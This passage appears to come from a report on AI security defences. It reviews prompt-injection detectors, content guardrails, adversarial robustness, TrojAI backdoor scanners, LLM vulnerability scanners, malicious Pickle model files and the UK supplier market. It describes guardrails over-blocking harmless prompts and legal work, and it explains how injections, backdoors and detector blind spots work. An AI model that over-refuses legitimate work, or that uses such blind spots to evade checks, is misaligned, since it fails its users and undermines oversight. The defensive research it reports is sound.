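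A judge's performance also depends on the wording of the question. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings with the same Llama model. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. With the wording that produced the 93% rate, the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, mainly studied how well a classifier performs on a collection of prompts that it has never seen. The usual method is to pool several collections, train on part of the pool and test on the rest. Fomin instead took 18 collections, with 105,000 prompts in total, and left out one at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC was 0.996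 with the usual method and 0.912 with whole collections left out.

An average AUC of 0.912 is still far better than guessing, but the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen collection and 42.8% in another. Fomin suspected that classifiers partly learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack, and found that a simple model could tell which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise better did not close the gap.

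Fomin also ran three released products on the same prompts. LlamaGuard, which Meta built to catch harmful requests, caught 97.4% of those and 27.4% of indirect injections. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% of harmful requests and 37.3% of indirect injections. ProtectAI's detector caught no harmful requests and 8% of indirect injections. ProtectAI built it to detect injection, so missing harmful requests isn't a defect, but a company that bought it as general protection would have a large gap in its defences. Neither Meta product could process the tool descriptions in an agent's input, so Fomin couldn't test them on attacks that use those descriptions.

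All of these studies used fixed collections of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector would lower its detection rate further.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A 1% false-positive rate means 100 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless items, and how much that matters depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the office agent's software returns 10,000 outputs a day and 10 of them contain an injection. These numbers are invented, since few organisations know their own. A detector that performs as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, catching 82.2% of attacks at the 1% threshold, gives these results:

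Harmless outputs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Injected outputs flagged: 10 × 0.822 ≈ 8

Share of alarms that are real: 8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 99.9) ≈ 7.6%

About one alarm in thirteen is a real attack. A person who checks every alarm looks at roughly 108 outputs a day and finds 8 attacks, while 2 more get through. Some offices would accept this, especially if the agent can send confidential files to strangers.

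A detector that catches 2.1% of attacks, as PIGuard did on the same benchmark, would still raise 100 false alarms a day, but its expected catch would fall to 0.21 attacks a day, or about one every five days. In that time, the office would get nearly 500 false alarms, and more than 45 attacks would get through. Well before the first real alarm, staff would probably start approving alarms without reading them.

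The 1% rate is a convention for comparing detectors, but an operator can choose a stricter threshold and accept more missed attacks. At its default setting, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. In the example, the τ-bench rate would produce about 70 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless output in 1,200 and still catch 82.2% of attacks. Test sets with a few hundred harmless outputs are too small to show whether any detector can do this, so an office would need to run the detector on several thousand of its own harmless outputs.

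In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) made a similar calculation for two detectors they had trained. With 999 harmless prompts for every attack, as in the office example, 7.0% of the better detector's alarms would be real, and 3.8% of the other's.

The better detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the usual kind of test. F1 combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are real, with the true-positive rate (R), also called recall, in the formula 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a score of 1 means no errors of either kind. Yet the same detector blocked 31.4% of a set of harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had picked from public collections because they touched on security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. At every threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95, each detector they trained still blocked well over 10% of these prompts.

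Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so 31.4% isn't a forecast for ordinary traffic. How far it applies depends on what an organisation's users write about. Customers who ask a bank about its fees will rarely use such language. A software company's help desk, whose customers report security problems, would see much more of it, so a detector that works well at the bank could be unusable there at the same threshold.

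The type of error also varied with the subject. In programming text, the weaker detector caught 43.5% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. In legal text, it caught 99.2% of attacks and flagged 25.4% of harmless inputs, although the second figure varied widely between training runs. A law firm using this detector would complain about blocked work, while a software company would have few complaints but miss many attacks.

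Extra training data helped only on test prompts that resembled it. Shire and Kim retrained the better detector with 419 extra harmless examples, written to look like attacks. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. They didn't test whether harmless examples from the same sources as those public prompts would have worked better.

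### A bank's own definition of an injection

JPMorgan has trained small models on harmless queries from its own logs. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guardrails for two of the bank's internal projects, a search engine for financial reports and an FAQ chatbot for a cash management product.

Filters for insults or threats can use fairly standard definitions, but the bank also wants to block things that would be harmless elsewhere. Lakara and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a banking chatbot to write computer code, or to answer in a language it isn't meant to use. They suggest that a bank may want to count both as prompt injections, since the user is steering the system away from its assigned job. A ready-made injection detector isn't designed to flag a polite request for code, and a programming assistant that blocked such requests would be useless. This definition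 of prompt injection is broader than the usual one, but it follows from treating an attack as a breach of somebody's policy.

To build the injection guardrail for the search engine, Lakara and colleagues took 500 harmless queries from its logs and had language models generate 500 unsafe ones. Half of the unsafe queries broke the bank's own rules and half were general injections. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a model small enough to run cheaply on every query, on these 1,000 queries. The test set contained only real queries that people had labelled, 467 safe and 114 unsafe. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

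| Model | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained by the bank | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Nomic-v1.5, trained by the bank | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

On injection, the small trained model clearly beat GPT-5.2, a much larger general model from December 2025, with a macro F1 of 0.92 against 0.73. The second guardrail was meant to catch off-topic questions to the FAQ chatbot, and the models differed much less in accuracy on this task. On 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries, the trained model was right 76% of the time and GPT-5.2 72%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few queries. A filter that let every query through would have been right 77% of the time, and the untrained Gemma model's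 scores match those of such a filter. The trained model still had the best macro F1, which gives credit for catching the rare unsafe queries, but its score of 0.66 is not strong.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Lakara and colleagues built the winning model, and outsiders can't check results on the bank's private data. Another language model wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, and a person who knew the bank's rules might have written a better one. The injection result is still good evidence that a company with unusual rules gains from training a model on them, but weaker evidence that every company needs to, because a model has less to learn from ordinary rules.

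The training procedure isn't specific to banks. It needs a written rule and a sample of harmless queries, which a factory's help desk or a hospital could also provide. A common standard could plausibly require a procedure like this, even though each organisation would get a different detector.

### Guardrails for unwanted content

Guardrails for unwanted content can lose accuracy on new prompts, even though organisations agree more about which requests are harmful than about which are injections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails, from companies including Meta, Google and IBM, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but managed only 33.8% on the new ones. One of IBM's guardrails had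 the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These figures need a correction, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would therefore score worse on the new prompts even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both groups. This happened with Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, although Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each group. Qwen3Guard's drop remains almost as large after the correction. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

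Young suggests that the developers may have trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, or more open to dispute. One example Young gives is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access or information. A company that trains its staff to resist such tricks would want it answered.

Some newer guardrails are meant to handle such disagreements by reading the organisation's policy along with the text. If this worked, one product could serve everyone, and only the written policy would change. *LPG* (2026) tested whether such models follow the policy. Removing the whole policy lowered the accuracy of three models by 12 to 20 percentage points, so they do use it. The researchers then removed only the rules that a forbidden text had broken, which made the text acceptable. Qwen3-4B,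 a general model, changed its verdict in 64% of these cases, and in 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% and in the rest kept flagging text that no remaining rule forbade.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports a similar problem in image models that were trained under one of five content policies and tested under all five. With ordinary training, a model that had learned the policy at one end of the scale treated every image as safe and scored 0% under the other four. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

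A guardrail's accuracy also depends, though less, on where the text appears. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 guardrails on users' prompts, on models' final answers, and on the reasoning that some models write before answering. The average F1 scores were 75.8%, 70.5% and 66.3%. For the guardrail that did best on reasoning, the scores on prompts and reasoning differed by only four points, so an organisation that can choose among the best products may not need a separate one for each type of text.

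Larger changes of format cause larger failures. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UniGuard* that PolicyGuard-4B, a guardrail that checks agents for breaches of policy, had an F1 score of 87.6% on the benchmark made for it, but 7.1% on a different benchmark of agents' recorded actions. As a remedy, they wrote out 1,000 cases from public collections in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions, and trained a small guardrail to give the same verdict on a case whatever its format.

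Before this training, the model scored 9.8%, 4.3% and 56.7% on three benchmarks in formats unlike those its original developers had used. Afterwards it scored 66.4%, 64.8% and 74.9%, and it did about as well as before on ordinary prompts and answers. This large improvement from a modest amount of data suggests that some of the specificity in today's products comes from how developers train them rather than from the problem itself. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the model can handle subjects, tools or policies that the training data didn't cover.

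GPT-5.2, which did worse than the bank's small model, did slightly better than UniGuard on two of these benchmarks and much better on the third. It scored 66.5%, 81.8% and 76.9%. A large general model may be the closest thing to a universal guardrail for organisations that can afford to run one on every input. But specialised models beat GPT-5.2 on two of the three benchmarks, and even its best score is too low for it to be an organisation's only protection.

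## Experiments on robustness, backdoor detection and scanning tools

Prompt injection detectors are no use for the factory's failure model, and they can't tell whether someone planted a backdoor in a model before its deployer downloaded it. Organisations have other tools for these problems, and researchers have tested how well some of them transfer from one kind of system to another. Tools that inspect model files depend very little on what the model is for, but making a sensor model robust requires knowledge of the particular plant.

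### Robustness to altered inputs

To measure how well a model resists evasion, in which an attacker slightly alters its input, researchers first decide which alterations count. They treat the input x as a list of numbers, add a change r to it, and usually allow any change whose size is at most ε, written ‖r‖ ≤ ε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) If f is the model and y is the correct answer, then

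robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which f(x + r) = y for every allowed r

A single alteration that works is enough to count the input as a failure.

The result depends on how the researchers measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Their ℓ∞ limit was 4/255, or about 0.016, which allows a faint change to the whole picture. Such a change can have an ℓ1 norm of 48, far above their ℓ1 limit of about 7.8. The ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few numbers, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

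The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training picture and teaches the model the right answer for the altered version. A model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ changes classified 71.0% of pictures correctly when attacked with such changes, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. A model trained against ℓ1 changes classified 53.1% correctly against the same attacker, so protection can carry over in one direction but not the other.

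Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the two kinds of protection can conflict. In their simplified problem, a model predicts whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it, but their sum predicts it well. A tiny change to every feature reverses the weak features' correlation with the label and barely affects the strong feature, so a model that resists this attack must rely on the strong feature. An attacker who can instead make a large change to one feature can reverse the strong one while barely affecting the sum of the weak ones, so resisting that attack means relying on the weak features. No model can resist both attacks, and averaged over the two, every model is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

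The conflict is milder in real pictures. A model trained against both kinds of attack scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them, about five percentage points below the 66.2% it could have reached at best without any conflict. By comparison, leaving one kind of attack out of training lowered the ℓ∞ model's score by more than fifty points. However, training against a list of attacks doesn't cover combinations of them. Another model, trained against ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind and 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

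More recent work covers many more kinds of alteration. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 21, including simulated fog, snow, blur and image compression. These matter because norm limits can't represent the realistic ways pictures vary (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). When Wang and colleagues trained a model briefly against one kind after another, it lost more robustness than it gained overall. Training against norm-limited changes helped against most of the other distortions, but training against most of those distortions weakened the model against norm-limited changes.

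Mixing the kinds of attack throughout training worked much better. Wang and colleagues' method picks one kind at each step, according to how much training on it has recently helped against all of them. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly too. Five other ways of mixing the attacks, including picking at random, reached between 51.2% and 52.1%. So one model can acquire moderate resistance to many kinds of attack, and the choice of mixing method has little effect on robust accuracy. Computing time differed more, with the best-scoring method taking about 13 hours and Wang and colleagues' taking 40 minutes.

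An average overstates these models' robustness, because a real attacker would choose whichever kind of attack works. Union accuracy is stricter because it counts a picture only if the model withstands every kind, so it can't exceed the model's accuracy against the most damaging one. *RAMP* (2024), a method for defending against several norms at once, reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *S2O* (2026) has since set new records on CIFAR-10 at two settings of the limits.

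An average also depends on the weight given to each kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave each norm-limited attack six times the weight of the others. On photographs of house numbers, they gave the extra weight to snow, blur and fog, to imitate the needs of a self-driving car. The training method was the same in both cases, but someone had to decide which attacks mattered for the application.

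### Why the definition doesn't fit sensor readings

The factory can't simply borrow a norm limit from image research. Small limits make sense for images largely because a person wouldn't notice the change, but no one checks thousands of vibration readings by eye. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for models that work on tables of data, notes that what counts as imperceptible varies by domain. By then, researchers had proposed several measures of imperceptibility for such data, but had not compared them with one another or checked them against human judgement.

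A single ε would also treat one degree of temperature and one ampere of current as changes of the same size. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a model that helps to align equipment in a particle accelerator, sets a separate limit for each channel based on how much its signal normally varies. Some changes within these limits still match no possible signal after the software rescales the readings. The readings also arrive in sequence, so an alteration has to stay consistent as each new reading comes in. The paper treats an alteration that fools the model for only one step as spurious.

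Physical links between sensors rule out many more alterations. When a motor works harder, its current and temperature usually both rise, so a false current reading is suspicious if the temperature doesn't match it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites research in which detectors rejected alterations that ignored such links. The links are hard to list by hand in a complex plant, so *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) estimates them from the plant's normal readings. A realistic robustness test for the factory would need limits for its own sensors and the physical links specific to its machines, and another plant would need different ones.

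The training method transfers to other uses better than the definition does. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), researchers have adapted standard image attacks and adversarial training to models that predict how long a machine will last. ConfGuard is a monitor for language-model agents that plan maintenance. Its calibrated physical model lets the operator set the false-alarm rate and bounds the damage that an attacker who adapts to the monitor can do. A monitor that only checks where data came from does neither. The guarantee depends on detailed knowledge of one kind of machine, which also makes the tool hard to reuse.

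### Backdoor detection in the TrojAI programme

Backdoors are a problem for every kind of model, so a detector that worked on all of them would be valuable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a search lasting several years for ways to find backdoors in finished models, run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They divided these into more than two dozen rounds, each devoted to one task, such as classifying images, answering questions or detecting malicious PDF files. Research teams received labelled examples and submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen.

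The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for a small addition to the input that reliably makes the model misbehave.

One version of weight analysis used much the same procedure for image, language and reinforcement learning models. It selected the parameters that best separated known clean models from known backdoored ones and fitted a simple linear classifier to those parameters. The researchers had to refit the classifier for each round. The table gives its AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

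| Kind of model | Labelled models for training | Linear weight classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 round | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 round | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

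The procedure carried over well from images to language and games, but it failed on one of the two rounds of object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture). The 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, while the 2023 round used a wider variety of both. The mix of models within a round evidently mattered at least as much as the type of task.

A model's training history also mattered. The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so two models trained from scratch may store the same thing in different places. Sorting the parameters by value before the analysis raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of small image models trained from scratch. For a group from the image classification round, which did not need this correction, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

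Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models, but the teams had to redesign the search for each domain. A program can adjust an image's pixel values gradually, but in text it has to swap whole words. In object detection, it also has to consider many possible objects and positions. A team led from Purdue University built the scanner ODSCAN for object detection and tested it on 594 models. Its detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classification. Some existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes, while ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds.

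The same team's tool for language models, BAIT, had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted methods. BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it with unusual confidence once it has the first word, so BAIT tries every possible first word and checks what follows. When NIST revised one of the language-model rounds, BAIT got a perfect score on the new version without adjustment, which is good evidence that a detector can work across similar language models. But the method relies on the attacker wanting a fixed piece of text, and some later backdoors in the programme made models add newly written advertisements to correct answers.

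The programme's evaluators tried to measure how specialised the detectors were by running them on rounds they weren't built for. The evaluators couldn't run them on other kinds of model at all, so they compared three rounds of image classification. Several of the detectors that one team built for the second of these rounds also worked on the first, but none did well on the third. The team's detectors for the third round did well on the first and reasonably well on the second, which suggests that exposure to more varied models made them more general.

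Detectors' performance could also depend on how reliably the backdoor worked. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. But the effect was small in a question-answering round, where a similar change lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05.

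Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques for one type of AI often fail on another, and that moving a technique between domains took significant work even when the general idea stayed the same. Peraton, one of the participating companies, however, built a framework that works with any model design and any kind of data. It measures how a model normally responds to variations of clean inputs and rejects new inputs that produce unusual responses, but it is more accurate when the user makes assumptions about the kind of data and the likely trigger.

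The owner's line of business has little effect on how a model is scanned. Two banks that download the same language model could share one scan. The factory's model is harder to scan, because weight analysis needs a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, and the factory may own the only model of its kind. A small experiment with simple image models needed only 20 example models, but someone would still have to build a comparable set for the factory.

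### Scanners that probe language models

A language-model scanner sends a model many hostile prompts and reports which ones worked. Its attacker component supplies the prompts, and its evaluator judges the answers. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four free scanners: Garak (associated with Nvidia), PyRIT (Microsoft), CyberSecEval (Meta) and Giskard (from a company of the same name). They ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 of the answers by hand to check the evaluators.

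The evaluators made many mistakes. Garak had the widest range of attacks, but its evaluator had an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful ones. Garak mostly searches answers for particular words. PyRIT and Giskard use a language model to judge the answers, and their judgments were more reliable. The tools also tested different things. CyberSecEval concentrates on whether a model writes insecure or malicious code, which matters a great deal for a software company but very little for the bank's chatbot.

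All four tools and all four models have changed since 2024, so the error rates can't be used to judge today's versions. The differences in design last longer. A Giskard user describes the system under test, such as an assistant that organises workshops. A language model then writes requirements for that system, and the scanner uses these requirements to create attacks and judge the answers. The bank could run the same program and get tests about fees and accounts instead. A baseline could require this procedure for every chatbot, but passing would mean something different for each one.

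The type of model limits where a scanner can be used more strictly than the application does. A scanner that sends prompts can't test the factory's model. The evaluators in this comparison also checked only a model's text output, so they wouldn't have detected an office agent sending a confidential file to a stranger.

### Scanners that inspect model files

Some attacks use the model's file rather than the model's behaviour. Pickle, a common file format for models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and a computer carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

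Scanners check such files before anyone loads them. Qin and colleagues ran three existing scanners on several groups of files, including 706 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The false-alarm rates count only the files that each scanner could read. Fickling flags anything it doesn't recognise as safe, so it flagged nearly everything. ModelScan looks for known dangerous functions, so it raised few false alarms, but it missed every example of one newly discovered attack. None of the three scanners could read another group of malicious files. All three flagged all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labelled "unsafe".

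Scanners also give conflicting results for other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners built into Hugging Face on models made with Keras, a library for building neural networks. Some harmless models contained a custom layer that can hold code. The scanner from the security company JFrog labelled them "Unsafe", while Protect AI's gave a milder warning. The site displays the most severe result, so users saw "Unsafe". None of the scanners supported Skops, a format for models made with the library scikit-learn, and the site labelled malicious Skops files "Safe". Scikit-learn is popular for small predictive models, so this gap could affect the factory more than the bank.

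Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows the loading instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses what the file uses each function for. On a set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it read every file, missed no attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. This is a large improvement, although DITTO may do less well on attacks that others invent, because Qin and colleagues also built the test set and included attacks they had discovered. As with an office agent's actions, the same function can be legitimate in one file and malicious in another. But here the evidence needed to tell them apart is inside the file, so a vendor can build one scanner for everybody without knowing anything about the customer's business.

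Results still depend partly on the type of model. A restricted loader, which is an alternative to scanning, blocks any instruction that isn't on an approved list. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 20.2% of 252 harmless models. It rejected 70.6% of those from the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, because these models need unusual functions to rebuild some of their parts.

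Developers can avoid most of this trouble with formats such as Safetensors, which hold data and no loading instructions. A rule to accept models only in such formats would make equal sense at the factory, the bank and the office, and an assessor could check compliance by looking at the files. The rule wouldn't keep out a backdoor that an attacker had trained into the model, because such a backdoor is in the parameters, which are data.

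## What product catalogues and supplier surveys show about the market

Market counts cover far more tools than experiments, which test a few at a time. A count can show what vendors build and which needs few of them serve, but not whether a product works. One recent count is a catalogue of products compiled from public sources, and another is a survey of companies that sell AI security in the UK.

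### A catalogue of 239 products

The AI Defense Matrix Catalog sorts products that protect AI systems into a grid of 48 cells. In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu built the grid by pairing each of eight asset classes with each of the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to organising security work. The functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, a filter that blocks injected text in prompts belongs in the cell for protecting runtime data. A product can be in several cells, and each placement counts as one coverage claim. Zeltser gives the number of claims for the four classes with the most.

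| Asset class | What it includes | Coverage claims |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, documents the system looks up, an agent's memory | 244 |
| AI orchestration tools | The software that runs agents, its plug-ins and hidden instructions | 212 |
| AI agent identities | Agents' accounts, keys and permissions | 142 |
| AI model | The model's parameters and their origin | 116 |
| AI workload platforms | Servers that train and run models | not given |
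| AI-generated code | Programs that AI tools have written | not given |
| AI gateways and routers | Software that carries and filters traffic to AI services | not given |
| Training data | Datasets for training and further training | not given |

Almost half of the 239 products are in the cell for protecting runtime data, and more than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products offer any response to an attack, and two offer recovery.

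The catalogue's figures are compatible with most tools being narrow, even though only 16 products are in a single cell. The protect, detect and identify functions alone account for 816 claims, or about 3.4 per product, but 3.4 cells are only 7% of the grid. One mechanism can also fill several cells. A detector that flags an injection and then blocks it covers both detection and protection, and Zeltser notes that most guardrail products combine the two. About a third of all claims concern things a product supports beyond its main purpose. *The Convergence of AI and Data Security*, an analysts' report, puts the number of vendors at well over 100 and finds that most address only a narrow slice of the problem.

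The grid doesn't separate predictive from generative AI. Zeltser and Yu give an asset its own row if defending it requires something specific to AI, and they merge two assets if the same staff would defend both with the same tools. The bank's language model and the factory's failure model therefore share the "AI model" row, although a product in that row may suit only one. The factory's sensor readings belong under runtime data, which includes any input to a running model. But the safeguards Zeltser and Yu list for runtime data defend against prompt injection, poisoned documents, poisoned memories and leaks of sensitive content. The factory would probably find little of use among the hundred or so products in the catalogue's busiest cell.

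Because the rule for creating rows excludes assets that ordinary security tools already protect well, the catalogue can't show how much of AI security those tools could handle. When Zeltser and Yu asked other practitioners for comments, Zeltser wrote that the pair were "not certain" they had grouped the assets the right way. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* names two of the classes differently, with "AI traffic" in place of gateways and routers. Another grouping would give a different number of empty cells.

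### Coverage claims and empty cells

A product qualifies for the catalogue if it is on general sale or in public preview. Zeltser says he and Yu use AI tools to check the vendor's claims against public sources. This screening excludes much of what vendors advertise as AI security, including products that use AI to protect an ordinary network, single settings in larger platforms, and products announced in a press release but not available.

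None of these checks measures performance. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs would both fit the cell for protecting runtime data, but in Liu's AgentDojo test, one missed nearly every attack and the other caught most of them. A buyer can use the catalogue to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the shortlisted products.

An empty cell doesn't always mean a gap in protection. Yu observed that ordinary security relies mostly on technology to identify and protect assets, and more on people to respond and recover. Products should therefore become scarcer towards the right of the grid even if organisations are well prepared. The grid's recommendations for three of the response and recovery cells are generic measures. For example, restoring a crashed server takes much the same steps whether or not it runs a model.

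Nine response products and two recovery products are still very few. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more, but mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. The existing products handle particular steps, such as suspending an agent's account or reversing its actions. If an attacker hijacks the office agent, software may be able to cut off its access within seconds, but someone still has to work out which files it sent and tell the people affected.

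### A survey of UK suppliers

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the consultancy Pye Tait to survey suppliers and find out whether organisations could buy help in following its code of practice on AI security and the related European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) gives the results for 50 AI security suppliers and 200 software security suppliers. Pye Tait collected the answers between 26 November 2025 and 30 January 2026, mostly by telephone and mostly from directors and senior managers. The AI security sample is small, so each supplier counts for two percentage points, but it equals 45% of the number of AI security suppliers that DSIT had identified in the UK.

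92% of the AI security suppliers had heard of the code and 86% had heard of the standard. Just under half claimed to know each in detail. Before naming either document, Pye Tait had asked the suppliers what guidance they referred to when creating or selling their services. Half mentioned the code and 48% mentioned the standard, while 58% mentioned guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre and 54% mentioned their own internal processes.

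Suppliers could give several answers, so the 54% that rely on their own processes may well use published guidance too. Only 8% of the sample didn't know the code, so nearly all of the 54% must have known it, and ignorance of the published documents can't explain why so many use their own processes. Some suppliers told Pye Tait in interviews that the codes' high-level language isn't always specific enough to put into practice, which is a likelier reason.

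The service suppliers mentioned most often overall was penetration testing, in which a customer pays people to attack its system and report the weaknesses. It was among the top three for every stage of a system's life that the survey covered. Their other methods varied. For the development stage, suppliers described custom evaluation frameworks, tailored risk analyses and tools they had built for themselves. DSIT concludes that secure AI development lacks the agreement on methods found in software security.

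Supply was more fragmented for deployment, maintenance and end of life, which the survey treated as one group. No service in this group had more than a handful of suppliers. Some suppliers did adversarial testing or monitoring, others installed updates or gave general IT support, and many described their monitoring as bespoke or experimental. Twenty-seven percent of the suppliers offered nothing to help customers dispose of data and models securely. That would matter to the bank when it replaces its chatbot, because the old system's logs may contain whatever customers typed.

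Most services were either free or expensive. Suppliers estimated what a typical customer pays per year for each of 236 services. The estimate was zero for 35% of the services, £50,000 or more for 37%, and in between for the other 28%. DSIT doesn't explain why some services were free. Some may be part of a product that the customer already pays for, and a few suppliers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Many suppliers told Pye Tait that there is no average customer, because the price depends on the organisation's size and needs.

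DSIT's main conclusion is more favourable, that the services on offer map well to all the principles in the code and the standard. For example, 78% of suppliers had a service whose main aim was to help customers evaluate threats and manage risks, and 77% had one for testing. If this is right, organisations that want to follow the code can find help with every part of it. It would also be evidence that AI security has a common core, since suppliers with very different methods claim to work towards the same 13 principles.

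The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Suppliers saw a one-line summary of each principle, without the detailed provisions beneath it, and said how far their services helped customers to meet it. A consultant who gives general advice could truthfully claim to help with most of the principles. DSIT acknowledges that companies may want to look good in research for a government client. In the software half of the survey, 71% of suppliers described themselves as offering specialist software security, whereas researchers working from company data had classed only 9% of the market as specialists. DSIT thinks the suppliers' figure is probably nearer the truth, but a gap that large is a reason to be cautious about any figure based on self-description.

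The survey also covers only sellers, so it can't show what customers use. Zeltser writes in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* that existing surveys of organisations measure AI adoption, incidents and policies, but not which AI assets those organisations protect. Zeltser and Yu have started a survey of buyers to find out.

### The number of UK suppliers

DSIT has also commissioned two counts of AI security suppliers based on their websites. *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) found 66 suppliers active in the UK. *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) found 111, an increase of 68% in about a year. The number of specialists rose from 14 to 32. The other 79 sell AI security as part of a wider range, and include large consultancies and cloud providers.

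Revenue grew much less than the number of companies. DSIT estimates that the specialists earned £68.6 million at the first count and £69.4 million at the second, while their staff grew from 277 to 417. Average revenue per specialist fell from about £4.9 million to £2.2 million, most likely because the new specialists are very small. DSIT warns that all these estimates are only indicative.

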